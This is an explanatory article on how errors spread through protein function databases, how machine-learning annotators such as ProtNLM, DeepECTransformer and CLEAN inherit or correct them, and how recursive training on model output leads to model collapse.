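Oxidases and dehydrogenases are easy to confuse. Rembeza and Engqvist tested four of their purified dehydrogenases in two assays. The enzymes passed electrons to a dye 50 to 100 times faster than to oxygen, but the peroxide assay gave the stronger signal because it is far more sensitive. Someone using only the peroxide assay could reasonably have called them oxidases.

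In both suspected cases, the chain starts with an experiment. This is a problem for any scheme that treats experimentally tested records as safe sources. A program that copied labels only from tested proteins to their close relatives would still have spread the oxidase label.

### Two and a half years of growth

Rembeza and Engqvist also compared the 2017 version of the class with one from 2019. The class had grown from 1,058 distinct sequences to 1,659, an increase of 601. (Their results section mistakenly gives 601 as the starting size.) The number of sequences with the expected domain fell by 11, so the number without it rose by 612. The estimated share of misannotated sequences rose from 78% to 87%.

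All of the net growth consisted of sequences that probably don't belong in the class. In 2017 there were three to four doubtful labels for every plausible one, and by 2019 there were six to seven. Two groups account for about three-quarters of the 612. The group containing the L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenases grew from 379 to 650 sequences, and the one containing the glycerol-3-phosphate enzyme grew from 24 to 220.

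This is better evidence of spreading errors than the yearly counts from 2009, because the new sequences joined groups that were already in the wrong class. But it doesn't establish that the errors were copied along a chain. BRENDA imports its predicted labels from UniProt, and a single automatic rule assigning the oxidase number to every protein of a certain type would have had the same effect. The errors would then all be one step from their source, and someone could remove them by correcting the rule.

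The percentages also depend on which organisms people sequence. Rembeza and Engqvist removed identical sequences but not nearly identical ones, so a species whose genome many laboratories sequence can contribute dozens of slightly different copies of the same mislabelled protein. These copies may account for part of the rise from 78% to 87%. Counting them all gives a biologist a distorted estimate of how many kinds of protein are mislabelled, but it does not distort the error rate for a program that learns from the database, because every copy is another training example.

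EC 1.1.3.15 was chosen for convenience, so it can't represent all enzymes, and by one rough measure it was much worse than average. In this class, 79% of sequences had less than 25% identity with any characterised or curated enzyme of their class, compared with nearly 18% across BRENDA.

### Audits since 2022

Later work on the same class broadly agrees with the experiment. Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, trained a model to predict EC numbers and applied it to the 2017 and 2019 sequences. It did not assign the number 1.1.3.15 to 86% of the first set and 90% of the second. The model learned from Swiss-Prot labels, and no laboratory tested its predictions, so this agreement is not experimental confirmation. Rembeza and Engqvist had earlier run two established annotation tools on the 2017 sequences, with quite different results. eggNOG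 kept the oxidase label for 292 of them, or 28%, while HAMAP kept it for none, although 14 proteins had shown oxidase activity in the laboratory.

The conference abstract *Experiment-based computational method for proper annotation of the molecular function of enzymes* gives a similar figure for other enzymes, predicting that more than 60% of 10,000 sequences in the families it covers are misannotated. Like the two main studies, it deals with selected families, and people who look for misannotation tend to select families where they expect to find it.

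Price and Arkin (2024), in *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes*, avoided much of this problem by drawing a random sample. They used experiments in which researchers disable thousands of genes in a population of bacteria, one gene per cell, and see which mutants die out on a particular food. If mutants without a certain transporter do badly only on fucose, the transporter probably carries fucose. From 500 randomly chosen genes with such a specific effect, Price and Arkin could infer the functions of 186 enzymes and transporters.

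They then compared these functions with automatic labels. Copying the label of the closest match in Swiss-Prot gave the right answer for 69% of the proteins. KEGG's annotation tool also got 69% right, and NCBI's RefSeq pipeline got 50%. Excluding vague or missing labels, which made up many of the failures, raises the three figures to 80%, 84% and 88%. About half of the proteins came from one well-studied genus, *Pseudomonas*, so they should have been relatively easy. No method got more than 31% right among the 13 proteins from outside the best-studied phylum of bacteria. Price and Arkin believe the labels stored in GenBank and TrEMBL are probably much worse than the fresh ones they tested, but they cite older studies for this and did not measure it.

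Their results also come close to measuring the rate of new errors. When the nearest Swiss-Prot protein was at least 80% identical, only one of 47 copied labels was wrong. Between 50% and 80% identity, about 15% were wrong. Between 35% and 50%, 34% were wrong, even counting only matches with a specific label. Distant matches are normal. In a random sample of 2,000 bacterial proteins, only 28% were at least 40% identical to any characterised protein.

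Schnoes and colleagues found a 40% error rate for 2005. If a single transfer between distant relatives goes wrong a third of the time, hard families could get close to that rate without much inherited error. Compounding may therefore have contributed less to it than the phrase "error propagation" suggests.

The one error among the close matches, however, seems to have come from a chain of copied labels. A transporter protein from the bacterium *Herbaspirillum seropedicae* is specifically important for growth on fucose. Its nearest match in Swiss-Prot is 80% identical and has a label naming ribose, galactose or methyl galactoside. Price and Arkin think this label is also wrong, and that a curator probably based it on two *E. coli* proteins that are only 44% to 47% identical to the one in Swiss-Prot. Copying a label from an 80% match is normally very safe, but that score doesn't reflect the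 weaker matches on which the Swiss-Prot label was probably based.

The newest audit covers whole genomes. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) examined how their own curators used the published literature to revise the protein labels that came with ten bacterial genomes. The curators renamed 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. The group checked a sample of 1,907 changes and found that roughly half were only stylistic. From this sample, they estimate that an average of 13% of the proteins in each genome received a new functional label, with a range from 5% to 23%.

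This figure isn't quite an error rate, because the changes include cases in which a "hypothetical protein" acquired a function or a general label became more specific. Caspi and colleagues say they did not measure the gain in accuracy. The figure also misses wrong labels on unstudied proteins, since curators can only correct proteins that somebody has published on. It is lower than the figures from the selected enzyme families, as expected for a sample that includes every protein in a genome.

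None of these audits repeats the 2009 analysis on current data, so nobody knows whether the rise continued in those 37 families. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) found the opposite trend in automatic labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions. Judged by changes between successive UniProt releases, these labels had improved significantly and become about as reliable as the labels that curators assigned without experimental evidence from the literature.

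The two findings are compatible. Škunca and colleagues followed labels that UniProt revises from one release to the next, so a better method can improve old records as well as new ones. Schnoes and colleagues studied a collection in which most labels remain as submitters left them. The vocabularies also differ, since a Gene Ontology term can be quite general, while every label in the 2009 study named a particular reaction. The error rate doesn't have to grow with the number of copied labels if somebody keeps recomputing them from good sources.

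### How much harm the errors have done

Biology plainly isn't in trouble, even if a large share of enzyme labels is wrong. Pop and colleagues therefore think the errors have done limited harm, because they cancel out, good data outweigh them, or follow-up experiments catch them.

In EC 1.1.3.15, the wrong labels are all the same and outnumber the plausible ones, so adding data has made the problem worse. Pop and colleagues cite Rembeza and Engqvist as an example of follow-up work that limits the damage, but that experiment required 122 synthetic genes and examined only one of the more than 8,000 classes in BRENDA. Pop and colleagues also accept that such checks divert scarce resources from other research, and that the harm may be greater than people realise.

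Caspi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They imagine a biologist whose experiment points to ten genes. If 13.5% of genes have a wrong label, and the errors are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the ten does. The arithmetic is right, but the chance varies by genome, from 42% at the lowest error rate among their ten bacteria to 92% at the highest. The calculation also counts missing labels like "hypothetical protein" as wrong, though these are unlikely to mislead anyone. Their other examples, such as a company pursuing a drug target labeled with the wrong function, are hypothetical too.

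Pop and colleagues also describe one documented case, an enzyme error that lasted more than twenty years. Almost every database listed the enzymes as ureidoglycolate hydrolases, which release ammonia, when they were ureidoglycolate lyases, which release urea. The error spread to numerous research projects. Most biologists barely noticed, but people who worked on that pathway were misled for much of their careers.

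Much of the disagreement depends on how specific a label the user needs. For only 5% of the 186 bacterial proteins that Price and Arkin studied, the closest Swiss-Prot match failed to indicate even the right general type of enzyme or that the protein was a transporter. For 31%, the match was wrong or too vague about the exact function. A researcher can therefore use automatic labels with some confidence to estimate roughly how many transporters a bacterium has, but not to determine what it can eat or to choose an enzyme for a particular reaction. The optimistic view of Pop and colleagues seems right for the first use but too generous for the other two.

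Some of the harm would be hard to detect, because biologists looking for new functions tend to start with unlabelled proteins and have little reason to examine mislabelled ones. Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that the mislabelled sequences of EC 1.1.3.15 include proteins with undiscovered functions.

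## Models that label proteins after learning from the same databases

A program that copies labels between related proteins can't name a protein if it finds no suitable relative. More than 50 million of UniProt's roughly 200 million records were named only "uncharacterized protein" when the database began using a language model to name them, according to the European Bioinformatics Institute's announcement *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. A trained model can label any sequence. But it learns from the labels already in the databases, including the wrong ones, and the labels it produces may be added to the same databases.

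### How ProtNLM names a protein

ProtNLM (Protein Natural Language Model) is a Google model that takes an amino-acid sequence and generates an English name for the protein. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of its developers, compares it to machine translation. The model first learned general patterns from about 30 million unlabelled sequences, as Bateman and colleagues describe, and then trained on labelled ones. For whole proteins, the labels were names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL.

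Adding TrEMBL made the training set far larger but also brought in unreviewed names, so the developers first removed or standardised those they considered unsuitable. This step can catch a vague or badly formatted name, but it is unlikely to catch a fuconate dehydratase labelled "mandelate racemase", because that is a valid name for a different protein.

ProtNLM gives each name a score that estimates how likely the name is for that sequence, with a score near one meaning high confidence. Because the model learned what is likely from existing names, a mistake repeated across a whole protein family in the training data may well get a high score.

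In UniProt's release 2022_05, the developers began using an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many separately trained models. Some of these models also read the name of the organism. The protein name "capsid protein", for example, is more likely if the organism is a virus, because it describes part of a virus's shell. An ensemble reduces errors that arise by chance during training, but all of its models learned from UniProt names and presumably share the mistakes common in those names.

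The developers also built a tool that gathers evidence for a prediction. It searches for the predicted name on the protein's own UniProt page and on the pages of related proteins. A match is reassuring if an experiment supports the related protein's name, but much less so if a program copied that name or ProtNLM generated it.

### How good the names were

*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025), a review, summarises the tests of ProtNLM in its developers' draft paper. ProtNLM reproduced the protein's existing name exactly in 57% of test cases. Curators examined a sample of the others, and the developers estimated from it that another 35% of all predictions were correct. There was no clear evidence for or against the remaining 8%.

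These figures probably overstate how well the model names uncharacterized proteins. An exact match only shows that the model's name is the same as the database's, so a reproduced database error counts as a success. The test proteins were also ones that a person or program had already been able to name, whereas UniProt's usual automatic systems could not name the uncharacterized ones.

Another check relied less on existing names. ProtNLM had named about 1,500 uncharacterized proteins "Cas9", an enzyme that laboratories use to edit genes. The developers predicted the structures of these proteins and searched the Protein Data Bank for similar ones. Of the 100 proteins with the highest scores, 68 resembled Cas9 and 16 resembled Cas proteins similar to it. UniProt later adopted ProtNLM's names for 49 million of its 56 million uncharacterized sequences.

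ProtNLM did worse on families that nobody had characterised. In *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (2023), Durairaj and colleagues grouped related proteins and compared the names that the model's first release had given them. One group had 53 proteins with the same predicted fold, but their names included those of unrelated proteins, such as "integrase", "NADH-quinone oxidoreductase subunit F" and "dynein light chain". The group occurs in bacteria and their viruses, which have no dynein.

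Durairaj and colleagues found 290 such groups, containing 37,211 sequences in total. That is very few compared with 49 million, but they looked only at groups of more than 50 proteins and could detect only inconsistent names. If ProtNLM had given a whole family the same wrong name, they would have missed the error.

### What became of the names

From release 2023_01, UniProt required a higher score and automatic corroboration before showing a ProtNLM name. Many proteins with invented names went back to being labeled "uncharacterized protein". Bateman and colleagues report that ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins by release 2024_04. The stricter rules probably account for most of the fall from 49 million, though UniProt was also removing redundant genomes.

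Protein databases have rarely corrected so many labels so easily. UniProt could withdraw the names together because it knew which ones ProtNLM had generated, but it had no control over copies elsewhere. MaizeGDB, a database of maize genetics, had made its own files from the original 2022 list. *Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* (Svedberg, Winiger and colleagues, 2024) used ProtNLM to label 229 genes in an insect parasite after its own method had found no function for them. Neither set of labels changes automatically when UniProt withdraws a name.

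ProtNLM remained part of UniProt's annotation system in late 2024, when Bateman and colleagues were exploring with Google how to extend it to other fields of a record. The 2026 cut to TrEMBL must have removed some of the names ProtNLM had assigned, though how many remain is unknown. UniProt (2025) planned to keep unreviewed records outside the reference proteomes only if they had experimental annotations or other important data, such as a 3D structure, and few uncharacterized proteins have such data.

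It is also unknown whether later versions of ProtNLM exclude model-written names from their training data. Gane said in 2022 that the developers understood the sources of UniProt's names better than before and had stricter criteria for future training sets, but she did not mention names written by ProtNLM itself. About 11% of all UniProt records had such names in release 2024_04, so a new model trained on the whole database without excluding them would learn partly from its predecessor's output.

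### 453 predictions for *E. coli*

DeepECTransformer uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict EC numbers instead of names. Its developers trained it on 22 million enzymes from UniProt, according to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025). At least 97% of these came from unreviewed records, even if they included every Swiss-Prot entry.

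The developers then applied the model to *E. coli* proteins of unknown function and published EC numbers for more than 450 of them. One was YciO, which Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied over a decade earlier. She knew that the prediction was wrong, and this led her group to check the others. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared 453 predictions with databases and published experiments, one protein at a time:

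| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Less precise than UniProt's existing label | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by evidence | 119 |
| Repetitions of the same EC numbers | 126 |

If the less precise labels count as correct, 166 predictions (37%) were right. This figure overstates the model's ability to predict labels it had not already seen, because some of the answers were in its training data, a problem called training-data contamination. For 121 of the proteins, UniProt listed the same EC number that the model predicted, and 87% of these numbers (about 105) were already in the version of UniProt used for training, so the model could have memorised them. Excluding those proteins, only about 18% of the predictions were right.

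Of the 119 contradicted predictions, 42 confused a protein with a relative that has a different function, the familiar error of overprediction. The other 77 were wrong in other ways. For example, DeepECTransformer labelled the protein YjhQ as mycothiol synthase, EC 2.3.1.189, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. UniProt labelled the protein more cautiously, with only the first three parts of the number, 2.3.1. A curator who looked up the pathway would have seen the problem, but the model predicts from the sequence alone.

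The evidence against the 126 repetitions is less direct. A bacterium can have many enzymes with the same EC number. For example, *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues rejected most of the repetitions because the proteins belonged to the wrong families, and did not have a contradicting experiment for every one. But even without the repetitions, the model made 119 predictions that evidence contradicts and only three that were both correct and new to UniProt.

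These proteins were unusually hard to label, since curators and existing programs had already failed to do so fully. The results therefore don't give DeepECTransformer's error rate on ordinary enzymes. They are more relevant to its use for making new discoveries.

### Three predictions in the test tube

DeepECTransformer's developers tested three of their predictions in the laboratory, and all three proteins showed the predicted activity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept only the result for YgfF as confirming the protein's function. YgfF belongs to a subgroup that an earlier classification had linked to the same reaction.

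They consider the second protein, YjdM, uncertain. It broke down phosphonoacetate in the test tube. If that were its job, one would expect its gene to be near the genes for transporting or using such compounds, but in most other bacteria it is not.

YciO produced the expected compound about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, the enzyme known to make it in *E. coli*. Cells need TsaC even when they produce extra YciO, so YciO cannot have the same function. Its weak activity may be left over from the two proteins' shared ancestor.

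Part of this dispute is about what an EC number should mean. YciO does catalyse the reaction, which might be useful to a chemist looking for a starting point for engineering a new enzyme. But a biologist reading a genome wants to know what the protein does in the cell, and the label is false for that purpose.

### CLEAN and newer models

Other models have corrected errors in the databases. *Enzyme function prediction using contrastive learning* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes CLEAN, which converts each protein sequence into a point in a high-dimensional space. Training moves proteins with the same EC number closer together and proteins with different numbers further apart, concentrating on those that are easy to confuse. CLEAN then compares a new protein with the average position of the known proteins for each EC number.

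Yu and colleagues tested CLEAN on 36 halogenases, a little-studied group of enzymes that attach atoms such as chlorine to other molecules. In UniProt, these proteins were either uncharacterized or had labels that conflicted with the literature. CLEAN labeled 87% to 100% of them correctly, depending on how many parts of the EC number had to match, while DeepEC, an older program, labeled 11% correctly.

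The group tested three of the disputed proteins in the laboratory. UniProt had labelled MJ1651 as an enzyme that attaches chlorine or fluorine, but CLEAN predicted that it uses water to split a small molecule called SAM, and the experiments confirmed this. TTHA0338, which came from a family with no known function, catalysed the same reaction, as both CLEAN and an ordinary similarity search had predicted. The third protein could attach chlorine, attach fluorine and split SAM, as CLEAN had predicted.

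These are real corrections, but the group chose the proteins because their labels were in dispute, so three successes are weak evidence of how often CLEAN is right. On 392 enzymes added to Swiss-Prot after CLEAN was trained, its precision was 60%, so about four in ten of the EC numbers it predicted were wrong. It would be useful for finding doubtful labels but risky for replacing them automatically. When its confidence is low, CLEAN can give just the first three parts of an EC number, much as Schnoes and colleagues recommended.

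General-purpose language models can now attempt to label proteins too. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 identified a plant protein as a peptidase, "possibly a deubiquitinase", although the database entry had a quite different name. The protein does contain a deubiquitinase domain, but a preprint had described its family eight months before the structure appeared, so the answer might have been in the model's training data. Removing known proteins from the training database no longer prevents contamination when models learn from scientific papers. The paper also reports that a model placed another protein in the right family, the aspartic proteases, but named the wrong member and described that member's biology.

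Such errors are hard to spot because they read well. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) found that the model's most common error was a fluent, consistent description of a different protein family. The model also added details that were not in the curated entry, apparently because its training examples were detailed. Its mistakes were skewed towards human proteins, which were especially common in those examples.

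Prabakaran and Bromberg try to make such output safer with ProtTale, a model that writes a description and estimates its reliability. On 1,031 Swiss-Prot proteins it had not seen, a simple filter based on this estimate raised the share of confident matches from 26.5% to 44.4%. A finer score raised it to 90%, presumably for far fewer proteins. ProtTale was about as accurate as four other methods but succeeded on different proteins, so agreement between such models should be better evidence than agreement between copies of one label. The models may still share errors from their training data.

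### How a learned error differs from a copied one

Copied errors affect similar sequences, as with the twelve "mandelate racemase" records. Anyone who finds one such error can check similar sequences for the same mistake, and there may be an original record to correct.

DeepECTransformer's repeated errors had a different pattern. It labelled 12 of the *E. coli* proteins as histidine kinases, though none resembled any histidine kinase family. Experiments had already shown that eight of them had other functions, and that one of those eight helps transport iron. Copying labels between similar proteins would not connect these 12, so searching for relatives of one would not find the others.

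De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a model can't distinguish between functions, its predictions follow how often each label occurs in the training data. To examine this, they estimated how much each amino acid influenced the predictions. A few positions strongly influenced the correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the protein's function, while hardly any position stood out in the incorrect ones, as we would expect if the model was mostly guessing.

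The problem is likely to arise often because most functional labels are rare, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Powers Protein Functional Annotation*. But it isn't inevitable. Yu and colleagues found that CLEAN stayed accurate on rare EC numbers, while DeepEC and another classifier, ProteInfer, favoured common ones.

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 proteins in a database are labelled "histidine kinase", all correctly. A model then labels 1,000 unfamiliar proteins, none of which is a histidine kinase, by guessing in proportion to the existing labels, and gives this label to about 30 of them. The label still makes up about 3% of the enlarged database, so counting labels would not reveal that about half of the histidine kinase labels are now wrong. If the model instead guesses common labels more often than their share of the database, and gives this one to 120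 of the new proteins, 80% of the histidine kinase labels are wrong and the label is more common in the next model's training data.

Learning can also remove isolated errors that copying would preserve. In a model like CLEAN, one mislabelled protein among a hundred barely shifts the group's average position. But in a class like EC 1.1.3.15, the average would mostly reflect mislabelled proteins.

A learned error usually has no single source record, so correcting one training example may change nothing. The developers can retrain the model or change its threshold, which may repair many labels at once but can also make correct labels wrong.

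### Model labels as training data

*Deep Prior Framework* (2026) used nine classifiers to label 38.6 million of the 199 million unreviewed proteins in UniProt, keeping only predictions with scores of at least 0.999. It recommends these labels to curators for choosing which proteins to test, and to developers as training data for "even more powerful next-generation models".

At that threshold, the classifiers' average precision on test proteins was 95.6%. If this held for the whole collection and each protein had one label, about 1.7 million labels would be wrong. But precision also depends on how common a function is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the proteins that have a certain function and wrongly labels one in a thousand of the others. If 2% of the test proteins have the function, about 95% of the labels it assigns are right. If only 0.2% of the proteins in the database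 have it, about 64% are right, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

Training a model on its own predictions can work. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned partly from its own filtered predictions. But the 38.6 million newly labelled proteins outnumber the entries in Swiss-Prot by 67 to one, so a model trained equally on every example would learn mainly from the earlier classifiers' predictions. Laboratory tests would show which predictions were wrong. Without such tests, training on the predictions adds new sequences but no new evidence about what those proteins do.

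## Training a model on the output of the previous one

In recursive training, researchers fit a model to some data, use it to generate a new data set, fit the next model to that, and repeat. Because each model generates whole examples, the next model's training data need not contain anything from outside the loop. By contrast, when a protein classifier learns from an earlier classifier's labels, the sequences still come from nature.

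*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training set, so that later models misrepresent the original data. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution (the rare cases). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

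### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the process to three kinds of error.

Sampling error arises because every data set is finite. A sample seldom has exactly the same proportions as its source, and it may miss rare items. Larger samples reduce this error.

Capacity error arises when no setting of the model's parameters can match the data. If the data form two separate clusters and the model is a single bell curve, the best fit puts its peak in the empty space between them, no matter how much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next generation's data follow a single bell curve, which the next model can match exactly.

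Fitting error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Developers tend to reuse their procedures, so this error can skew each new model in the same direction.

Sampling error is random, while capacity and fitting errors are systematic. Most of the mathematical work on model collapse is about sampling error, probably because it is the easiest of the three to calculate.

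### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). We draw *n* numbers from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance.

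If we then draw *n* numbers from the fitted curve and repeat, the expected variance is multiplied by the same factor each time. After *t* generations, it is (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup> times the original variance. With *n* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, and about 37% is left after 100 generations.

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's mean differs a little from that of the curve it came from. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. Pooling the output of thousands of separate chains would recover the original variance, because the spread lost within each chain reappears as differences between chains.

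Most single chains keep less of their original variance than the 37% average, because a few chains that keep a large variance pull the average up. The median chain keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance of a single chain still tends to shrink. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the variance, and many such steps shrink it toward zero. Shumailov and colleagues used this unbiased estimate in their Gaussian theorem and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by the behavior of a single chain, because developers of large models can't afford to run many chains and average them.

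Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly *n* generations, where *n* is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, that would take roughly a million generations. Increasing the sample size each generation can stop the decline. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, about 98% of the expected variance remains indefinitely, whereas adding 100 each time only slows the loss. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves more generally that collapse occurs in such models unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

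### Why rare cases vanish first

Large samples help much less with rare items. A simple model might learn only how often each word occurs, then generate a new corpus of the same size by drawing words at those frequencies. A word expected to occur once in the new corpus has a 37% chance of being absent. The chance is 5% for a word expected three times and about one in 20,000 for a word expected ten times. A word missing from one corpus has zero frequency in the next model, so it can never return.

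More common words also disappear eventually, because their counts fluctuate randomly until they reach zero. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the word's count in the original corpus. In this simple model, a word that occurs once is more likely than not to be gone after two generations. A word that occurs ten times reaches that point after about 27 generations, and one that occurs a hundred times after about 290. The same math describes genetic drift, in which small populations lose gene variants. Eventually only one word remains, and Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last equals its share of the original corpus.

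How easily a fact is lost depends on how many times it appears in the corpus, not on its share of the text. A fact that appears ten times in a trillion words is about as likely to be lost as one that appears ten times in ten thousand. A larger corpus therefore protects a rare fact only if the fact appears in it more often.

Unlike the word-counting model, actual language models can produce sentences they have never seen, so a missing phrase may come back. They can also produce errors that no earlier corpus contained.

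### A language model and its own Wikipedia

Shumailov and colleagues tested recursive training on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

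The paper reports perplexity on the real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. OPT-125m started at 115, and fine-tuning on real text brought it down to 34. For later generations trained without any original data, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means an increase of that size over 34. If so, even the worst models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

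In a second setting, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training set, and the model's performance declined only slightly. But they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the decline was small.

Later models wrote more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. They also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, an opposite change that can't be seen in the averages. For example, given a prompt about the architects of English parish churches, the first model wrote a muddled but relevant passage about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was a suspected cause of the decline, but penalising repeated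 phrases doubled the perplexity.

Sampling error was probably not the main cause. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and returns the most probable one. By design, this removes unlikely text in every generation, so it acts as a systematic error. The experiment was less severe than a closed loop in another way, because the prompts always came from the original articles.

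### Keeping the old data

The main setting also discards each data set after one use, which developers don't do in practice. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the training sets of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, presumably accumulating both human and generated text. They therefore compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old.

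The experiments used small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so the "real" data were already synthetic. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original. The results below are losses on held-out stories. Lower is better, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity.

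| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At 1.0 the model picks words according to the probabilities it assigns them, and at 0.3 it rarely picks an unlikely word. Replacing the data with text generated at a temperature of 0.3 raised the perplexity from about 6 to about 19,000 in ten generations, compared with 18 at 1.0. How a model generates text can evidently do far more damage than the finite size of the sample.

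With accumulated data, the loss fell slightly. The generated stories contain no new information about the originals, so the improvement probably came from training longer on a larger set. But size alone doesn't explain why accumulating data worked better than replacing it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained only on new synthetic data, in a set enlarged to match, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18.

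A model that predicts the shapes of molecules gave similar results over eight generations. An image model trained on photographs of faces did less well. Its error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replaced data. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender. Accumulation slowed the loss of rare features, but glasses and accessories still became scarce.

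### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from a batch of real examples with noisy answers. It then labels a second batch of inputs, and fresh noise of the same size is added to those labels. Each later model learns from all the batches so far and labels the next one in the same way.

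By generation *n*, the training set has *n* batches of equal size. Fitting the first *n* − 1 batches gives the previous model's weights, because that model was trained on those batches. Fitting only the newest batch gives the same weights plus an error from its fresh noise. The newest batch is 1/*n* of the data, so fitting all the batches together moves the weights by only 1/*n* of that error.

When data accumulates across generations, generation *n* therefore adds 1/n² of the first model's expected squared error. The total is the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. If each batch instead replaces the last, every generation adds as much error as the first, and after 100 generations the error is 100 times the first model's. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, but those training sets grow at the same rate as the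 accumulated one, the error after 100 generations is about 5 times the first model's and still rising.

This result is striking because the share of real data falls to 1% after 100 generations and keeps falling. But the synthetic batches haven't helped, since a developer who ignored them all and kept the first model would have 39% less error.

New real data change this. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie et al., 2026) studies the simpler problem of estimating an average when every round brings a mixture of real and synthetic data that nobody can tell apart. If at least half of each round's data are real, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. If more than half are synthetic, it falls much more slowly. With 90% synthetic data, the expected squared error rises at first, and after a hundred rounds it is still about 78% of its starting value, compared with 1% for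 purely real data. Without new real data, the same factor of π²/6 appears.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

In the regression above, each model's labels are right on average. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. They studied one round of training on a mixture. If *p* is the synthetic share, *c*² the average squared gap between the synthetic and true labels, *n* the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs and σ² the noise in the labels, then for large *n*

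error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks only the first term. The second remains because the fitted rule ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. The paper concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that enlarging the training set eventually stops improving the model.

The formula supports this conclusion but shows that the effect can be small. With σ² and *c*² both equal to 1 and 100 inputs, 1% synthetic data gives an error floor of 0.0001, and a developer would need a million examples before sampling error fell that low. At 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and sampling error falls to that level with 10,000 examples. Small shares of synthetic data are therefore mainly a problem for those with a great deal of real data, such as the developers of large language models.

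Giving the synthetic data less weight lowers the level at which the error stops falling, but as the amount of data grows, the best weight approaches zero. Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks that read handwritten digits. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, adding synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expect the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this.

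### When keeping the data is not enough

Linear regression is unusually well behaved, so the π²/6 limit might not carry over to other models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under certain conditions, all generations stay about as close to the truth as the first, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. A small change in the parameters must cause only a small change in the model's output, the data must carry information about every parameter, and the number of samples per generation must grow very slowly with the number of generations.

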